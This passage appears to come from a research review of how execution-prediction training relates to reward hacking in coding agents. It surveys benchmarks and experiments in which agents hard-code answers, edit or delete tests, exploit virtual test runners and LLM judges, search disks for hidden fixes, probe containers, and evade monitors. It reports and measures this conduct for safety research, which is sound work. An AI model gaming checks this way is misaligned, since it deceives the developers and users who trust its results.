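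A small weight on the prediction objective limits this, because pointless commands don't pass tests and GRPO makes them less likely whenever another attempt in the group succeeds. The protection is weakest on tasks the agent never solves, and absent when developers train on prediction alone. In ECHO's runs without a grader, scores on the familiar held-out tasks stayed within a point while the agent trained on less familiar ones, so it hadn't collapsed. But those runs were short, and their filter for malformed commands wouldn't have removed a valid but pointless command like `echo done`.

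Developers can also remove text that is easy to predict from the loss. ECHO leaves out the harness's warnings about badly formatted commands, which an agent could otherwise trigger at will. *Qwen-AgentWorld* describes a broader filter that compares the words in each action with the words in the environment's reply. The Qwen Team kept every token of replies that mostly contained new information, but only 5% of the tokens in replies that mostly repeated the action. The filter was meant to reduce noise, but it would also remove most of the training signal from a command like `echo done`.

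*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* gives some evidence that easy prediction targets can harm an agent. Before training with this method (RWML), Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a separate model on a tenth of the data and had it predict each remaining example ten times. They then discarded about 90% of the examples that this model consistently predicted well. On ALFWorld tasks of the type used in training, the agent succeeded 16.2% of the time before RWML, 34.4% after RWML with this filter, and 3.1% after RWML without it.

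The cause seems to have been the agent's mistakes. About 43% of its actions were invalid, and Yu and colleagues conclude that these failures dominated the reward. When they used scripted rollouts with no invalid actions, the filter made much less difference (26.5% with it and 22.0% without). RWML collects its data before this training begins, so the agent can't add more easy examples as it learns, but an ECHO agent could because it generates new data throughout training.

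### Predictions that satisfy a judge

A vague answer can't get a low loss with ECHO, but RWML needs a way to judge whether a description in the model's own words is good enough. Yu and colleagues compared their embedding reward with scores from a much larger language model, Qwen3-235B. One version of this judge scored descriptions 0 or 1, and the other could give partial credit. The table shows success rates in percent.

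| Reward for predictions | ALFWorld | Customer service |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 13.0 | 31.9 |
| Embedding similarity | 32.6 | 38.8 |
| Judge, 0 or 1 | 14.5 | 31.3 |
| Judge, partial credit | 3.6 | 33.7 |

The paper prints only one example of an exploit. The agent is about to walk to a countertop, and it predicts that the next observation "will describe the contents of countertop 1" or mention anything special about it. The real observation lists an apple, bread, knives, a potato and other objects. The prediction names none of them. The judge's instructions required all the important information to be present, but the judge still gave the prediction full marks.

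This example shows that the judge could be fooled, but not how often. The lower success rates could also come from ordinary errors in judging. But Che and colleagues found that rewarding the same 7-billion-parameter model at random raised its ALFWorld success rate to 30.4%, so noise alone doesn't seem to explain the lower rates. A model can't exploit random rewards, but it learns to write vague predictions if a judge consistently accepts them. This comparison is only suggestive because the two experiments used different training runs.

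Yu and colleagues suggest that stronger models are less prone to this, because the 8-billion-parameter model in the customer service test was affected less. But that test also used a different environment, which could explain the difference. The embedding reward is also imperfect. It accepted more of RWML's predictions than human reviewers did, because the reviewers rejected any with an error that could affect the agent's next decision.

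The Qwen Team saw a similar exploit while training *Qwen-AgentWorld* with a language-model judge. The model began adding praise to its predicted observations, such as "completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", and repeating terms from the judge's instructions.

In response, the team gave the judge only the predicted observation, without the model's reasoning, and told it to require an exact match wherever the correct output was fully determined. The team also added a program that checks some predictions and gives each either 0 or full marks. The judge and the program contribute to the reward in a ratio of 9 to 1. If the reward is a weighted sum, the program alone can't prevent exploitation. A wrong prediction that gets full marks from the judge would earn 90% of the maximum reward, while a correct one that the judge rates at 80% would earn 82%.

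### Replacing the container with a model

Running code for training is expensive, because each project needs a container with the right versions of all its libraries, and many projects are hard to build at all. Sun, Song and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-World*, replaced the containers with two language models and a simple file system. An attempt at a repair then works as follows:

1. When the agent reads, searches or edits files, an ordinary sandbox carries out the command. The project's files are therefore real.
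2. When the agent runs code, a transition model predicts the printed output, the error messages and the exit code.
3. When the agent submits its repair, a virtual test runner reads the changed code and the tests. It writes a test report and then gives a reward of 1 or 0.

The transition model and the virtual test runner also receive the maintainers' repair, which the agent doesn't see. Sun and colleagues trained both on about 26,000 examples of program output and 21,000 test results from agents working in real containers. They made versions with 32 and 72 billion parameters.

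In a test of the transition model, the same agent received either real or predicted output, and the final tests ran in real containers. The agent solved 68.4% of SWE-bench Verified with real output, 60.2% with output from the larger transition model and 55.2% with output from the smaller one. The larger virtual test runner classified 77.0% of repairs correctly, and 78.0% of the repairs it passed were correct. The smaller one did almost as well, at 75.4% and 77.9%. By these figures, both accepted a little over a quarter of the faulty repairs.

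Even so, agents learned useful skills in this environment. Fine-tuning on successful simulated rollouts raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 6.2% to 52.0%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 55.0%. In a separate comparison, an agent that learned from 5,700 simulated rollouts (52.2%) did about as well as one that learned from the same number of real rollouts (51.4%).

When the virtual test runner chose the best of eight attempts, the score rose to 68.2%. This score is hard to compare with other agents' scores because the runner's input includes the hidden tests and the maintainers' repair, which nobody would have for a bug that is still open.

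### How an agent exploited the virtual tests

The virtual test runner writes out its reasoning before it produces its report. Sun and colleagues trained versions with and without this reasoning on 4,000 examples each. The version with reasoning classified 71.2% of repairs correctly, compared with 57.8% for the version without it. They then trained an agent with a runner that didn't write out its reasoning. After about 20 steps, the agent's rollouts suddenly became much shorter because it had learned to submit short, invalid repairs that the runner accepted.

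With the reasoning runner, the reward rose steadily and the rollouts shortened only gradually. This reward comes from the model that the agent might be exploiting, so the real tests are a better check of whether the repairs improved. On those tests, the agent improved by 3 percentage points, or 15 of the 500 issues. Sun and colleagues show one training run with each type of runner, so the evidence that reasoning prevents the collapse is limited.

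The danger also depends on how hard the tasks are. Suppose an agent repairs 100 of 1,000 bugs correctly, and the smaller runner makes errors at the same rates as on the repairs in Sun and colleagues' test. It would accept about 77 of the correct repairs and about 240 of the 900 faulty ones, so about three quarters of the rewards would go to faulty repairs even though the runner classifies most repairs correctly. GRPO would reinforce whatever those faulty repairs have in common.

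Real tests can also accept faulty code, but only when they don't check for the fault. A virtual runner can also accept it by misreading the code. The experiments with swapped operators showed that language models often rely on a symbol's usual meaning, so a reassuring function name or comment could influence a virtual runner even though it doesn't change how Python runs the code.

### Simulating the whole environment

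*Qwen-AgentWorld* is a more general simulator that covers terminals, software projects, tool calls, web search, Android, websites and desktop computers. It predicts everything the agent sees, including the contents of files, from a description of the starting state and the session history, whereas SWE-World keeps the files in a real sandbox.

Developers can also specify what should happen in the simulation. In one example, the simulated computer has only 2 GB of free disk space, so an installation has to download normally and then fail while unpacking. The Qwen Team reports that training with simulated environments produced gains beyond those from real environments alone. Developers can also block some exploits by controlling the simulator's replies. In simulated web searches, they can instruct the simulator not to reveal the answer, so the agent can't just look it up.

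A simulator without real files can lose track of what the simulated files contain. If it lost an agent's edit to a test, later commands might show the old version. The judge's scores for factual accuracy improved by 11.3% during reinforcement learning, more than those for any other quality, but they remained the lowest throughout. An agent trained in such an environment could learn habits that work only because of the simulator's errors.

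*From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) tries to prevent such errors by giving the simulator a structured record of the session, which it must read before deciding what changes. The simulator's prompt forbids inventing files or values that the record doesn't support. When the real environment would reveal information the simulator lacks, the simulator must write plausible content and record its uncertainty. It must also treat tool results and memory as evidence rather than instructions, which could help if an agent writes text meant to influence it. However, the simulator is a language model and may not always follow its prompt.

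### Predicting the reward directly

*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes World Reward Models, which predict only which of two programs would score higher. An agent choosing between the programs doesn't need to know everything they would print. The agents in the paper build machine-learning programs, and a single run can take hours.

Lee and colleagues prove that choosing a program by first predicting its execution can't beat the best possible choice made directly from the same information, because the prediction adds no new evidence. The proof covers only ideal decisions, so simulating a run step by step may still help a real model. They also show that learning to predict a whole log can lead a model to a worse choice. Suppose program A succeeds 80% of the time and program B 30%. Each log records whether the program succeeded, along with ten irrelevant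 yes-or-no entries that are "yes" 10% of the time for A and 90% for B. A model that must use a single "yes" rate for all eleven entries estimates 16% for A and 85% for B, so it chooses B, the worse program. Real models are far more flexible, but terminal logs contain many tokens that have little to do with success.

Lee and colleagues trained their model, ForeCritic, on 5,000 pairs of programs that had already run. It chose the better program in 79.4% of 12,438 new pairs, and in 71.5% of the 501 pairs where it had seen neither program in training. General-purpose language models were right 53% to 62% of the time. Lee and colleagues also used ForeCritic in three agents on ten tasks, with one run per task. The agents finished 4.4 to 7.5 times faster. Two kept nearly the same average score, and the third improved from 0.527 to 0.607. With a selector that was right only 56% of the time, all three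 scored lower than they originally had.

These agents used the predictions to search for programs and weren't trained on them, so they had less opportunity to learn ForeCritic's weaknesses than SWE-World's agent had to learn the virtual runner's. The search could still favour programs that ForeCritic overrates, and two of the agents ran no programs until the search had finished. Lee and colleagues recommend keeping real execution as verification and sending uncertain choices to execution or to a person. Sending on uncertain choices would catch ordinary doubtful cases, but the selector may be confident in a program that exploits it well and so not send it on.

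### What real execution still has to check

Running the final program shows whether the agent succeeded, but by then training may have reinforced many false successes. Developers who train with a virtual test runner therefore need to run some of the accepted repairs in real containers during training. If the runner starts out as accurate as SWE-World's and the tasks are similarly difficult, about 78 of every 100 accepted repairs should pass the real tests. If that number falls while the simulated reward rises, the agent is probably learning to exploit the runner. A sudden drop in rollout length, like the one Sun and colleagues saw, is a good reason to check sooner.

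However, real tests need a working container, which SWE-World was designed to avoid. Its new dataset of 16,600 tasks doesn't require that projects build successfully, so real tests may be unavailable for some tasks. Sun and colleagues used these tasks only to collect demonstrations. For reinforcement learning, where an agent has the most opportunity to exploit errors, they used three public datasets that come with containers.

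## What do measurements of exploitation show so far?

No published study appears to have measured exploitation in the same model with and without prediction training. Shrivastava and colleagues compared ECHO with GRPO alone but reported only pass rates. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* tests CWM's ability to break into computers, which is different from a tendency to cheat on programming tasks. The testers gave CWM ten machines from Hack The Box, a website where people practise this skill. When CWM failed at a step, they supplied the correct result and let it try the next one. CWM broke into none of the machines, completed 41.0% of the steps on average, and did no better than comparable open models.

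The remaining evidence is less direct. Some researchers trained models to predict execution and reported less "reward hacking", but they meant something else by the term. Others measured exploitation in models of different ability but did not examine how those models learned to predict.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A model can predict a program's output correctly and still be wrong about how the program ran. For the call `grow(5, 3)`, it might wrongly write that `total` is 9 when the loop ends and still give the correct answer, 11. *StepCodeReasoner* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward hacking because training on final answers rewards it as much as a correct account. The model does not attack the tests, since it only writes predictions and a real Python interpreter supplies the correct values.

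To discourage such answers, Wang and colleagues had another language model add print statements to each program, for instance after a loop and before a return. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model then learned to predict each printed value as well as the final output. Their variant of GRPO scores every value separately:

$$\hat A_i = \hat A_i^{\text{group}} + 0.3\, r_i\left(1 + \frac{1}{n-i}\sum_{j=i+1}^{n} r_j\right).$$

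Here $r_i$ is 1 if the model predicts the $i$-th of $n$ printed values correctly and 0 if not, and $\hat A_i^{\text{group}}$ compares this result with the results for the same value in the model's other attempts. The second term gives each correct value a bonus of 0.6 if every later value is also correct and 0.3 if every later value is wrong. For the last value, the sum counts as zero.

The table gives percent accuracy on CruxEval's output task. CodeI/O is an earlier method that trains on inputs and outputs with explanations in ordinary language.

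| Model | Printed values | Final answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before this training | 51.2 | 75.2 | 24.0 |
| CodeI/O | 56.8 | 62.5 | 5.7 |
| Fine-tuning, then rewards for final answers only | 66.3 | 84.5 | 18.2 |
| Full method, with rewards for every value | 80.7 | 91.6 | 10.9 |

Rewarding each value made the model's accounts of execution much more accurate. But the full method still got about a fifth of the printed values wrong, so, contrary to the paper's claim, it doesn't rule out correct answers from faulty reasoning. The difference between the columns is a poor measure of this problem because one column counts values and the other counts programs. CodeI/O has the smallest difference, although it does worse than the full method in both columns.

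The improvement also depends on writing the values out. Without print statements in the program, the model scored 84.8% on CruxEval. CodeReasoner, an earlier model of the same size that trained on final answers, scored 86.0%.

*Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses "reward hacking" in the same sense. Its method withholds the reward for every step after the first mistake. The paper claims that this resolves the problem completely, which is again a claim about the quality of the reasoning.

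Neither result shows whether an agent would tamper with its tests. Like Meta's traces, the print statements don't capture changes to files, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

### When an honest solution exists

Benchmarks of exploitation compare models that differ in size, training data and many other ways besides their skill at prediction, so they can't isolate the effect of that skill. They can still show whether more capable models tend to cheat less.

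In *EvilGenie*, 145 of the 154 programming problems have tests that agree with the problem statement, so a correct program passes. Gabor and colleagues gave these problems to three commercial agents: Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table gives the percentage of problems with each outcome. In the remaining 3.4% of its attempts, Gemini CLI deleted the test file after passing.

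| Outcome | Codex | Claude Code | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct | 77.2 | 42.1 | 58.6 |
| Honest but incorrect | 21.4 | 35.2 | 37.2 |
| Heuristic solution | 0.7 | 20.7 | 0 |
| Hard-coded answers or changed tests | 0.7 | 2.1 | 0.7 |

When these agents couldn't solve a problem, they usually submitted an honest attempt that failed. The last row totals five exploits in 435 attempts, too few to rank the agents. Claude Code's many heuristic solutions matter more for the comparison, because counting them as exploits would make it look far worse than the other two.

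Gabor and colleagues also ran ten models in a common agent harness. Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated far more than the others on the clear problems. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, exploitation fell as the share of problems solved rose, but across all developers there was no significant trend over time. Because the benchmark's difficulty is fixed, newer models have fewer problems on which they might have reason to cheat. As Gabor and colleagues point out, they may cheat on harder problems instead.

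*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on much larger programs. Its 30 tasks range from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. On average, a task has 59 visible tests, which check features separately, and 93 hidden tests, which check features in combination. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test does both in a single query. The hidden tests check only behavior that the specification requires.

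The benchmark measures reward hacking as the share of visible tests passed minus the share of hidden tests passed. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, passed more of the hidden tests and so had a smaller gap.

Most of the gap between visible and hidden test scores comes from accidental faults. When Zhao and colleagues examined the programs, they found few deliberate exploits. More often, features worked separately but failed together. They didn't consider one database to be deliberate cheating, even though it passed all the visible tests and only 35% of the hidden ones. A stronger programmer leaves fewer such faults, so the gap would shrink with ability even if the rate of deliberate exploitation stayed the same.

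Capable agents can also have large gaps. Zhao and colleagues used three search programs to choose which versions of a program the agent should develop further, and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 had gaps of about 43 to 48 points under all three.

One of the few deliberate exploits came from Codex, in a task to build a C compiler. The agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a "compiler" that looked up the answers. This passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program kept the lookup table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

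Adding visible tests that combine features cut the gap from 35 to 9 points for the database but raised it by 25 points for the compiler. Zhao and colleagues conclude that better tests help when an agent has the skill but lacks feedback, and can widen the gap when the combinations are too difficult for the agent.

### When no honest solution can pass

The other nine *EvilGenie* problems are ambiguous. Their tests accept only one of several valid answers, or contradict the problem statement. Codex hard-coded answers in four of the nine, Claude Code in three and Gemini CLI in two. In the ten-model comparison, o4-mini and GPT-5 cheated more on these problems than Claude Sonnet 3.7, which cheated most on the clear ones. Nine problems are too few to estimate rates precisely, but the difference for Codex, from under 1% on the clear problems to 44% on the ambiguous ones, is too large to dismiss.

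For *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) created a much larger set of tasks that cannot be passed honestly. They had a language model alter the tests for 103 hard contest problems and 349 issues from SWE-bench Verified, making two versions of each task. In the "one-off" version, one expected answer is wrong, as if the leap-year tests required True for 1900. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require two different results for the same input. For the SWE-bench issues, they checked that the maintainers' fix failed the altered tests.

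The agent's instructions are to follow the written description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if the tests are faulty. Any submission that passes is therefore an exploit, so the pass rate measures how often the agent cheats.

GPT-5, the best of the eight models at the original tasks, cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. More capable models generally cheated more, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. This agrees with the *EvilGenie* results for Anthropic's models. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not describe current models.

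On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder changed the test files in more than 79% of their exploits. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, such as creating an object that counts as equal to any text, or a function that returns a different result on the second call. Making the test files read-only stops edits to them but not the other methods.

Cheating rates depended heavily on the instructions. On the conflicting contest problems, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with the loosest prompt and 1% of the time with the strictest. The loosest prompt asked it to follow the description and pass all the tests, although no program could do both. The effect was smaller on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, where a looser prompt raised GPT-5's rate from 54% to 66%.

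Zhong and colleagues also let agents end the task by asking for human help. This lowered the cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. The two OpenAI models apparently did much of their cheating because they had to keep submitting until their turns ran out. The high rates are therefore less alarming for settings where an agent can report a faulty test, though many training environments don't offer that option.

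Gabor and colleagues also object that in many of the *ImpossibleBench* exploits, the agent corrects a faulty test. This breaks an explicit instruction, but a programmer might welcome the correction.

The kind of faulty test also affects how often models cheat. With a full set of tools, GPT-5 cheated about 0% of the time on the impossible contest problems, and Claude Sonnet 4 about 5%. On *EvilGenie*'s ambiguous problems, Codex with GPT-5 cheated 44% of the time and Claude Code with Sonnet 4 33%. Gabor and colleagues suggest that a model is more likely to hard-code an answer that the problem statement allows than one it contradicts.

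### When the task gets harder

If agents cheat because they are stuck, they should cheat more on harder tasks. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) tested this with text games in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*. They gave the agent a simulated set of files alongside each game, with opportunities to cheat such as a file containing the solution or source code with a usable bug. A program records when the agent uses one of them, so no human or language model has to judge the agent's work.

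Five models played each of three games ten times at each of five difficulty levels. The harder levels allowed fewer guesses in Wordle, added disks to the Tower of Hanoi, and shuffled a sliding puzzle more. For most combinations of model and game, the rate of cheating rose steadily with difficulty.

Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, found a similar pattern in software repair. He gave eight models 20 tasks from three large projects, the Linux kernel, FFmpeg and LLVM, with three runs per task. Each agent could read files and run commands but not change anything, and its job was to work out a repair. Gui had removed later versions of the code from the project's history and blocked the network, so there was no published repair to find. He therefore counted attempts to find one and grouped them by severity:

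- **Low:** looking for later versions through the project's history.
- **High:** searching the history's internal storage for deleted versions.
- **Critical:** searching the rest of the disk for newer code or hidden tests, or probing the limits of the container.

Nearly every model made such attempts, usually after an honest effort had stalled. None of the eight made any on two of the easiest tasks, which were to correct a malformed email address in a copyright notice and to add a missing file type to a table. Gui measured difficulty by how much the reward varied between repeated attempts at a task, so the "hard" tasks are ones that models sometimes solve, not ones that every attempt fails.

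On the last ten tasks, Gui recorded attempts by MiniMax-M3.1 Flash on nine, by Kimi K3 on four and by the older Kimi K2.7 on one. He also ran Claude Opus 4.8 as a baseline and recorded an attempt on only one of the 20 tasks, which was to fix a build failure. The model had inspected the installed packages, which he considers ordinary engineering. The same applies to every model on that task. Other searches of system folders may also have been innocent, so his totals probably overstate the amount of cheating.

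In one run, DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash reasoned that benchmarks often copy a whole project and then return it to an earlier state, so the repair might still be in the copy. It acted on this prediction about its environment by searching the project's history, the project's internal storage and the rest of the disk. The prediction was wrong, and after finding nothing the agent went back to planning a repair.

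In *SpecBench*, the gaps were also larger on larger programs. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. For the reasons above, the gap reflects unfinished work more than deliberate cheating.

*ImpossibleBench* shows the opposite trend, with models cheating more often on the impossible version of a SWE-bench task when the original was easier. Zhong and colleagues suggest that an agent has to understand a lot of code on a difficult task even to take a shortcut.

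### Rates do not carry over

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* also compares 12 models on 21 games, with five runs of three games each. In the two-player games, an agent can cheat by reading its opponent's instructions or by adding text to what the opponent sees. For six of the models, the table gives the percentage of runs with at least one exploit and the average share of games the model won when it didn't cheat.

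| Model | Reads solution | Uses bug | Reads opponent's instructions | Edits opponent's text | Honest wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 28 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 52.3 |
| o3 | 29.1 | 35 | 0 | 0 | 56.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8 | 36 | 0 | 0 | 58.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2 | 8 | 34.3 | 31.4 | 55.8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3 | 32 | 25.7 | 0 | 50.7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 10 | 28 | 60.0 | 5.7 | 56.9 |

A model that rarely exploits a task in one way may often do so in another. GPT-5.4 never read the solution file but used a bug in more than a quarter of its runs. Of the 12 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro used bugs least often and edited its opponent's text most often. An agent that doesn't tamper with its test files might therefore still look up a published fix or hard-code an answer.

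Ability doesn't predict cheating rates well either. Across the 12 models, the correlation between the average cheating rate and the share of honest wins is about 0.33. It falls to about 0.08 without Gemma 4, which won by far the fewest games. The share of honest wins is an imperfect measure of ability, because it leaves out every game in which the model cheated.

Some of the recorded exploits may not be deliberate. The game instructions don't forbid reading other files, so an agent may open one while exploring, and a weak player may trigger a bug by making an illegal move. But Roth and colleagues found that once a model had cheated, it almost always cheated again. In a test with ten consecutive games of Wordle, models often played several games before their first exploit and then kept using it. They learned the exploit from their memory of earlier games, whereas Wu and Tang's models learned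 theirs through training.

### Why ability can lower one rate and raise another

Much of the disagreement disappears if we separate how often an agent gets stuck, how often it then tries to cheat, and how often the attempt works. Suppose a weaker and a stronger model are equally likely to try to cheat when stuck. The numbers below are invented.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Solves a solvable task honestly | 40% | 80% |
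| Tries an exploit when stuck | 20% | 20% |
| An exploit, once tried, passes | 30% | 90% |
| Tries an exploit on a solvable task | 60% × 20% = 12% | 20% × 20% = 4% |
| Passes an impossible task | 20% × 30% = 6% | 20% × 90% = 18% |

On solvable tasks, the stronger model cheats a third as often because it is rarely stuck. On impossible tasks, both models are always stuck, and the stronger model's cheating rate is three times as high because its exploits work. The first measurement corresponds to the one in *EvilGenie*, which counts exploits whether or not they pass, and the second to the one in *ImpossibleBench*, which counts only passes.

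The same reasoning explains the conflicting results on difficulty. If a task is solvable, making it harder leaves more agents stuck, so more of them try to cheat. If it is impossible, all agents are already stuck, so added difficulty can only make the exploit harder to complete.

Prediction training could have the same effect as moving from the left column to the right, lowering the exploitation rate on solvable tasks and raising it on impossible ones without changing the model's tendency to cheat.

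Models clearly differ in their tendency to cheat. Anthropic's newer models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on impossible tasks, which even a more capable model can't pass without cheating. Training probably accounts for much of this variation. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), agents can exploit weaknesses in the files and scripts that score their work. According to Zhao and colleagues, the paper found that reinforcement learning raised the rate of exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%.

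*Countdown-Code* (2026) found that cheating in just 1% of the demonstrations a model learned from was enough to cause widespread hacking in later reinforcement learning. CWM's training data included other agents' commands, so if some of those agents cheated, CWM could have learned to cheat by imitation, regardless of what it learned about the results of its actions. ECHO has less of this risk because its prediction loss covers only the terminal's output.

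## How could one tell whether prediction training changed exploitation?

A model trained to predict terminal output may appear to cheat less than another model for reasons unrelated to prediction. It may be better at programming, its developer may have trained it harder against cheating, or the detector may miss the way it cheats. Researchers can often work out in advance which way these differences bias the comparison, and a controlled experiment can remove most of the bias.

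### Ability and difficulty

Prediction training could make an agent a better programmer, which could lower its cheating rate on solvable tasks and raise it on impossible ones without changing its tendency to cheat. The difficulty of the training tasks can also affect how often an agent cheats, and so mislead in a similar way. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B on LeetCode problems where it could overwrite the function that ran the tests. They made three training sets of equal size, on which the untrained model solved 20%, 38% and 49% of problems. All ten runs on the hardest set ended in reward hacking, compared with six of the ten on the easiest, where hacking also began about 70 steps later.

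The model was the same at the start of every run, so its initial tendency to cheat can't explain the difference. Prediction training might delay hacking in the same way if it let a model solve 49% of its problems instead of 20%. A fall from ten hacked runs to six would then be a benefit, but it wouldn't show that the agent's tendency to cheat had weakened.

### Opportunity and other training

An agent also has to get far enough into a task to cheat. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents machine-learning tasks with a shortcut that raises the public test score but fails on hidden data. Judges classified 20.8% of Kimi K2.5's runs as reward hacking, compared with 50.0% of GPT-5.4's. But Kimi K2.5 recorded no experiments in 99 of its 178 runs, and those runs account for most of the difference. Among runs with at least one recorded experiment, the rates were 46.8% and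 50.0%.

This bias could make prediction training look worse than it is. An agent that makes fewer invalid tool calls and runs out of time less often will reach more loopholes, even if it is no more inclined to use them.

Differences in safety training can bias a comparison between models from different developers. Prediction training could appear to reduce exploitation if the same model was also trained not to cheat, or to increase it if only the comparison model had safety training. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found that safety behaviour can partly suppress exploits even when a model has learned how the evaluator works. Models also respond differently to the same prompt. In BaitBench, a warning against shortcuts lowered GPT-5.4's exploitation rate by 24.4 points, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose by 8.3.

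For reasons like these, the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) does not infer an effect of model size from exploitation rates in different models. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* avoids some of the problem by comparing two DeepSeek models from the same family. The agent harness should also stay the same, though it may matter less. When Prasad and colleagues moved GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to a shared harness, one model's rate rose and the other's fell, each by four to five points, which could be chance.

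Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) measures this suspicion partly by looking for explicit statements of it in the models' reasoning. If prediction training made an agent better at recognizing an artificial terminal, the agent might cheat less in the experiment than in real use. There is no evidence yet that prediction training has this effect, but researchers could check by recording stated suspicions in every group and repeating some tasks in a more realistic setting.

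### Detectors that favour capable agents

*Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) tested whether language models can distinguish exploits from honest failures. An agent had to match orders with delivery records, and its visible score was the share of orders on its list that it had marked complete. It could cheat by removing unfinished orders from the list or by marking orders complete without evidence. A program labeled each attempt by replaying it, undoing any manipulation and checking whether the score fell.

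The agent's 60 attempts included 14 with a known exploit and 35 honest failures. With one prompt, an 8-billion-parameter Llama monitor caught 13 of the 14 exploits but also flagged 20 of the honest failures. With another prompt, it flagged no honest failures but caught only 4 exploits. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did better, catching 9 exploits and flagging 1 honest failure.

Kezendirane then scripted an exploit that the monitor's instructions didn't name. The agent added extra orders to the list and completed them, which raised the share of orders completed without advancing the required work. Gemini usually described these actions correctly but flagged none of the 30 cases.

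A monitor's false positives and false negatives both favour a more capable agent. The agent has fewer honest failures that the monitor could mistake for cheating, and it may find more unusual exploits, which the monitor is more likely to miss. A comparison that relied on such a monitor could therefore show less cheating after prediction training even if the real rate hadn't changed.

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) also found that detectors often accepted an exploit because the user in the transcript had accepted it. An agent that hides its exploits well enough to satisfy a user could therefore evade the detector too.

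Detectors become less reliable when developers also use them in training. When Wong and colleagues penalized attempts that a language-model judge flagged, the share of exploits with an explanation after the code rose from 5% to 29%, and such explanations made the judge slightly less accurate. In the first three runs, the judge's accuracy on the model's responses fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges not used in training also fell, by 30% to 34%, so using a new judge for the final measurement only partly solves the problem.

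A program that checks for a specific exploit is harder to mislead. In Kezendirane's experiment, two simple rules caught all 14 known exploits but also wrongly flagged one honest failure. Rules can't detect exploits that nobody anticipated, so people should also review a sample of rollouts without knowing which training the model received.

### The choice of denominator

Even with perfect detection, which of two models has the higher exploitation rate can depend on the denominator. In a hypothetical comparison, two models each attempt the same 100 tasks once, and only exploits that pass count.

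| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks passed | 20 | 80 |
| Passed by an exploit | 8 | 12 |
| Solved honestly | 12 | 68 |
| Not solved honestly | 88 | 32 |
| Exploits per task | 8% | 12% |
| Exploits per pass | 40% | 15% |
| Exploits per task not solved honestly | 9% | 37.5% |

Model B has a higher exploit rate per task, a lower one per pass, and a higher one per task not solved honestly. The rate per task gives the number of exploits to expect from a given amount of work. The rate per pass indicates how far to trust a passing result, and during training it is the share of rewarded attempts that are exploits. The rate per task not solved honestly comes closest to measuring how often a model cheats when it is stuck.

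It is still imperfect, because Model B might have been able to solve some of the tasks on which it cheated. Running the same tasks with the loophole closed would help show which ones. Suppose Model B then solved the same 68 tasks and six of the 12 it had exploited. That would leave 26 tasks it couldn't solve, of which it had cheated on six, or 23%. It would have cheated on the other six even though it could solve them.

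### The case for counting only passes

*Countdown-Code* measures exploits per pass in its tests on ordinary programming problems. It argues that an attempt that fails the visible tests has neither solved the task nor successfully exploited the tests, so it provides no evidence about reward hacking. If failures counted in the denominator, a model that failed every task would have an exploit rate of zero without having shown any resistance to cheating.

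This objection to counting all attempts is reasonable, but the rate per pass also depends on ability. If Model A solved 32 tasks honestly instead of 12 and still passed eight by exploits, its rate per pass would fall from 40% to 20% with no change in the number of exploits. Prediction training could easily lower the rate in this way.

Counting only passes also misses failed attempts to cheat, so Gabor and colleagues conclude that studies can't find every exploit if they examine only passing solutions. A comparison should therefore report attempted and successful exploits separately, along with the number of honest solutions.

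*Countdown-Code* uses its own environment, in which the true result is easy to check. As in the game Countdown, the model must combine a set of numbers into an expression that equals a target. It receives one file with the numbers, the target and a blank for the expression, and another with the code that checks the answer. It returns both files, so it can change the numbers, the target or the check. A separate program tests the expression against the original problem, and an attempt counts as reward hacking if it passes the check in the returned files but fails this test.

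When the researchers trained eight models directly with GRPO, only two learned to cheat. The researchers then fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every solution that passed the check in the model's files, including the roughly 1.2% that passed by cheating. During reinforcement learning after this fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B learned to cheat in 80% to 90% of attempts at their peak, while Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero.

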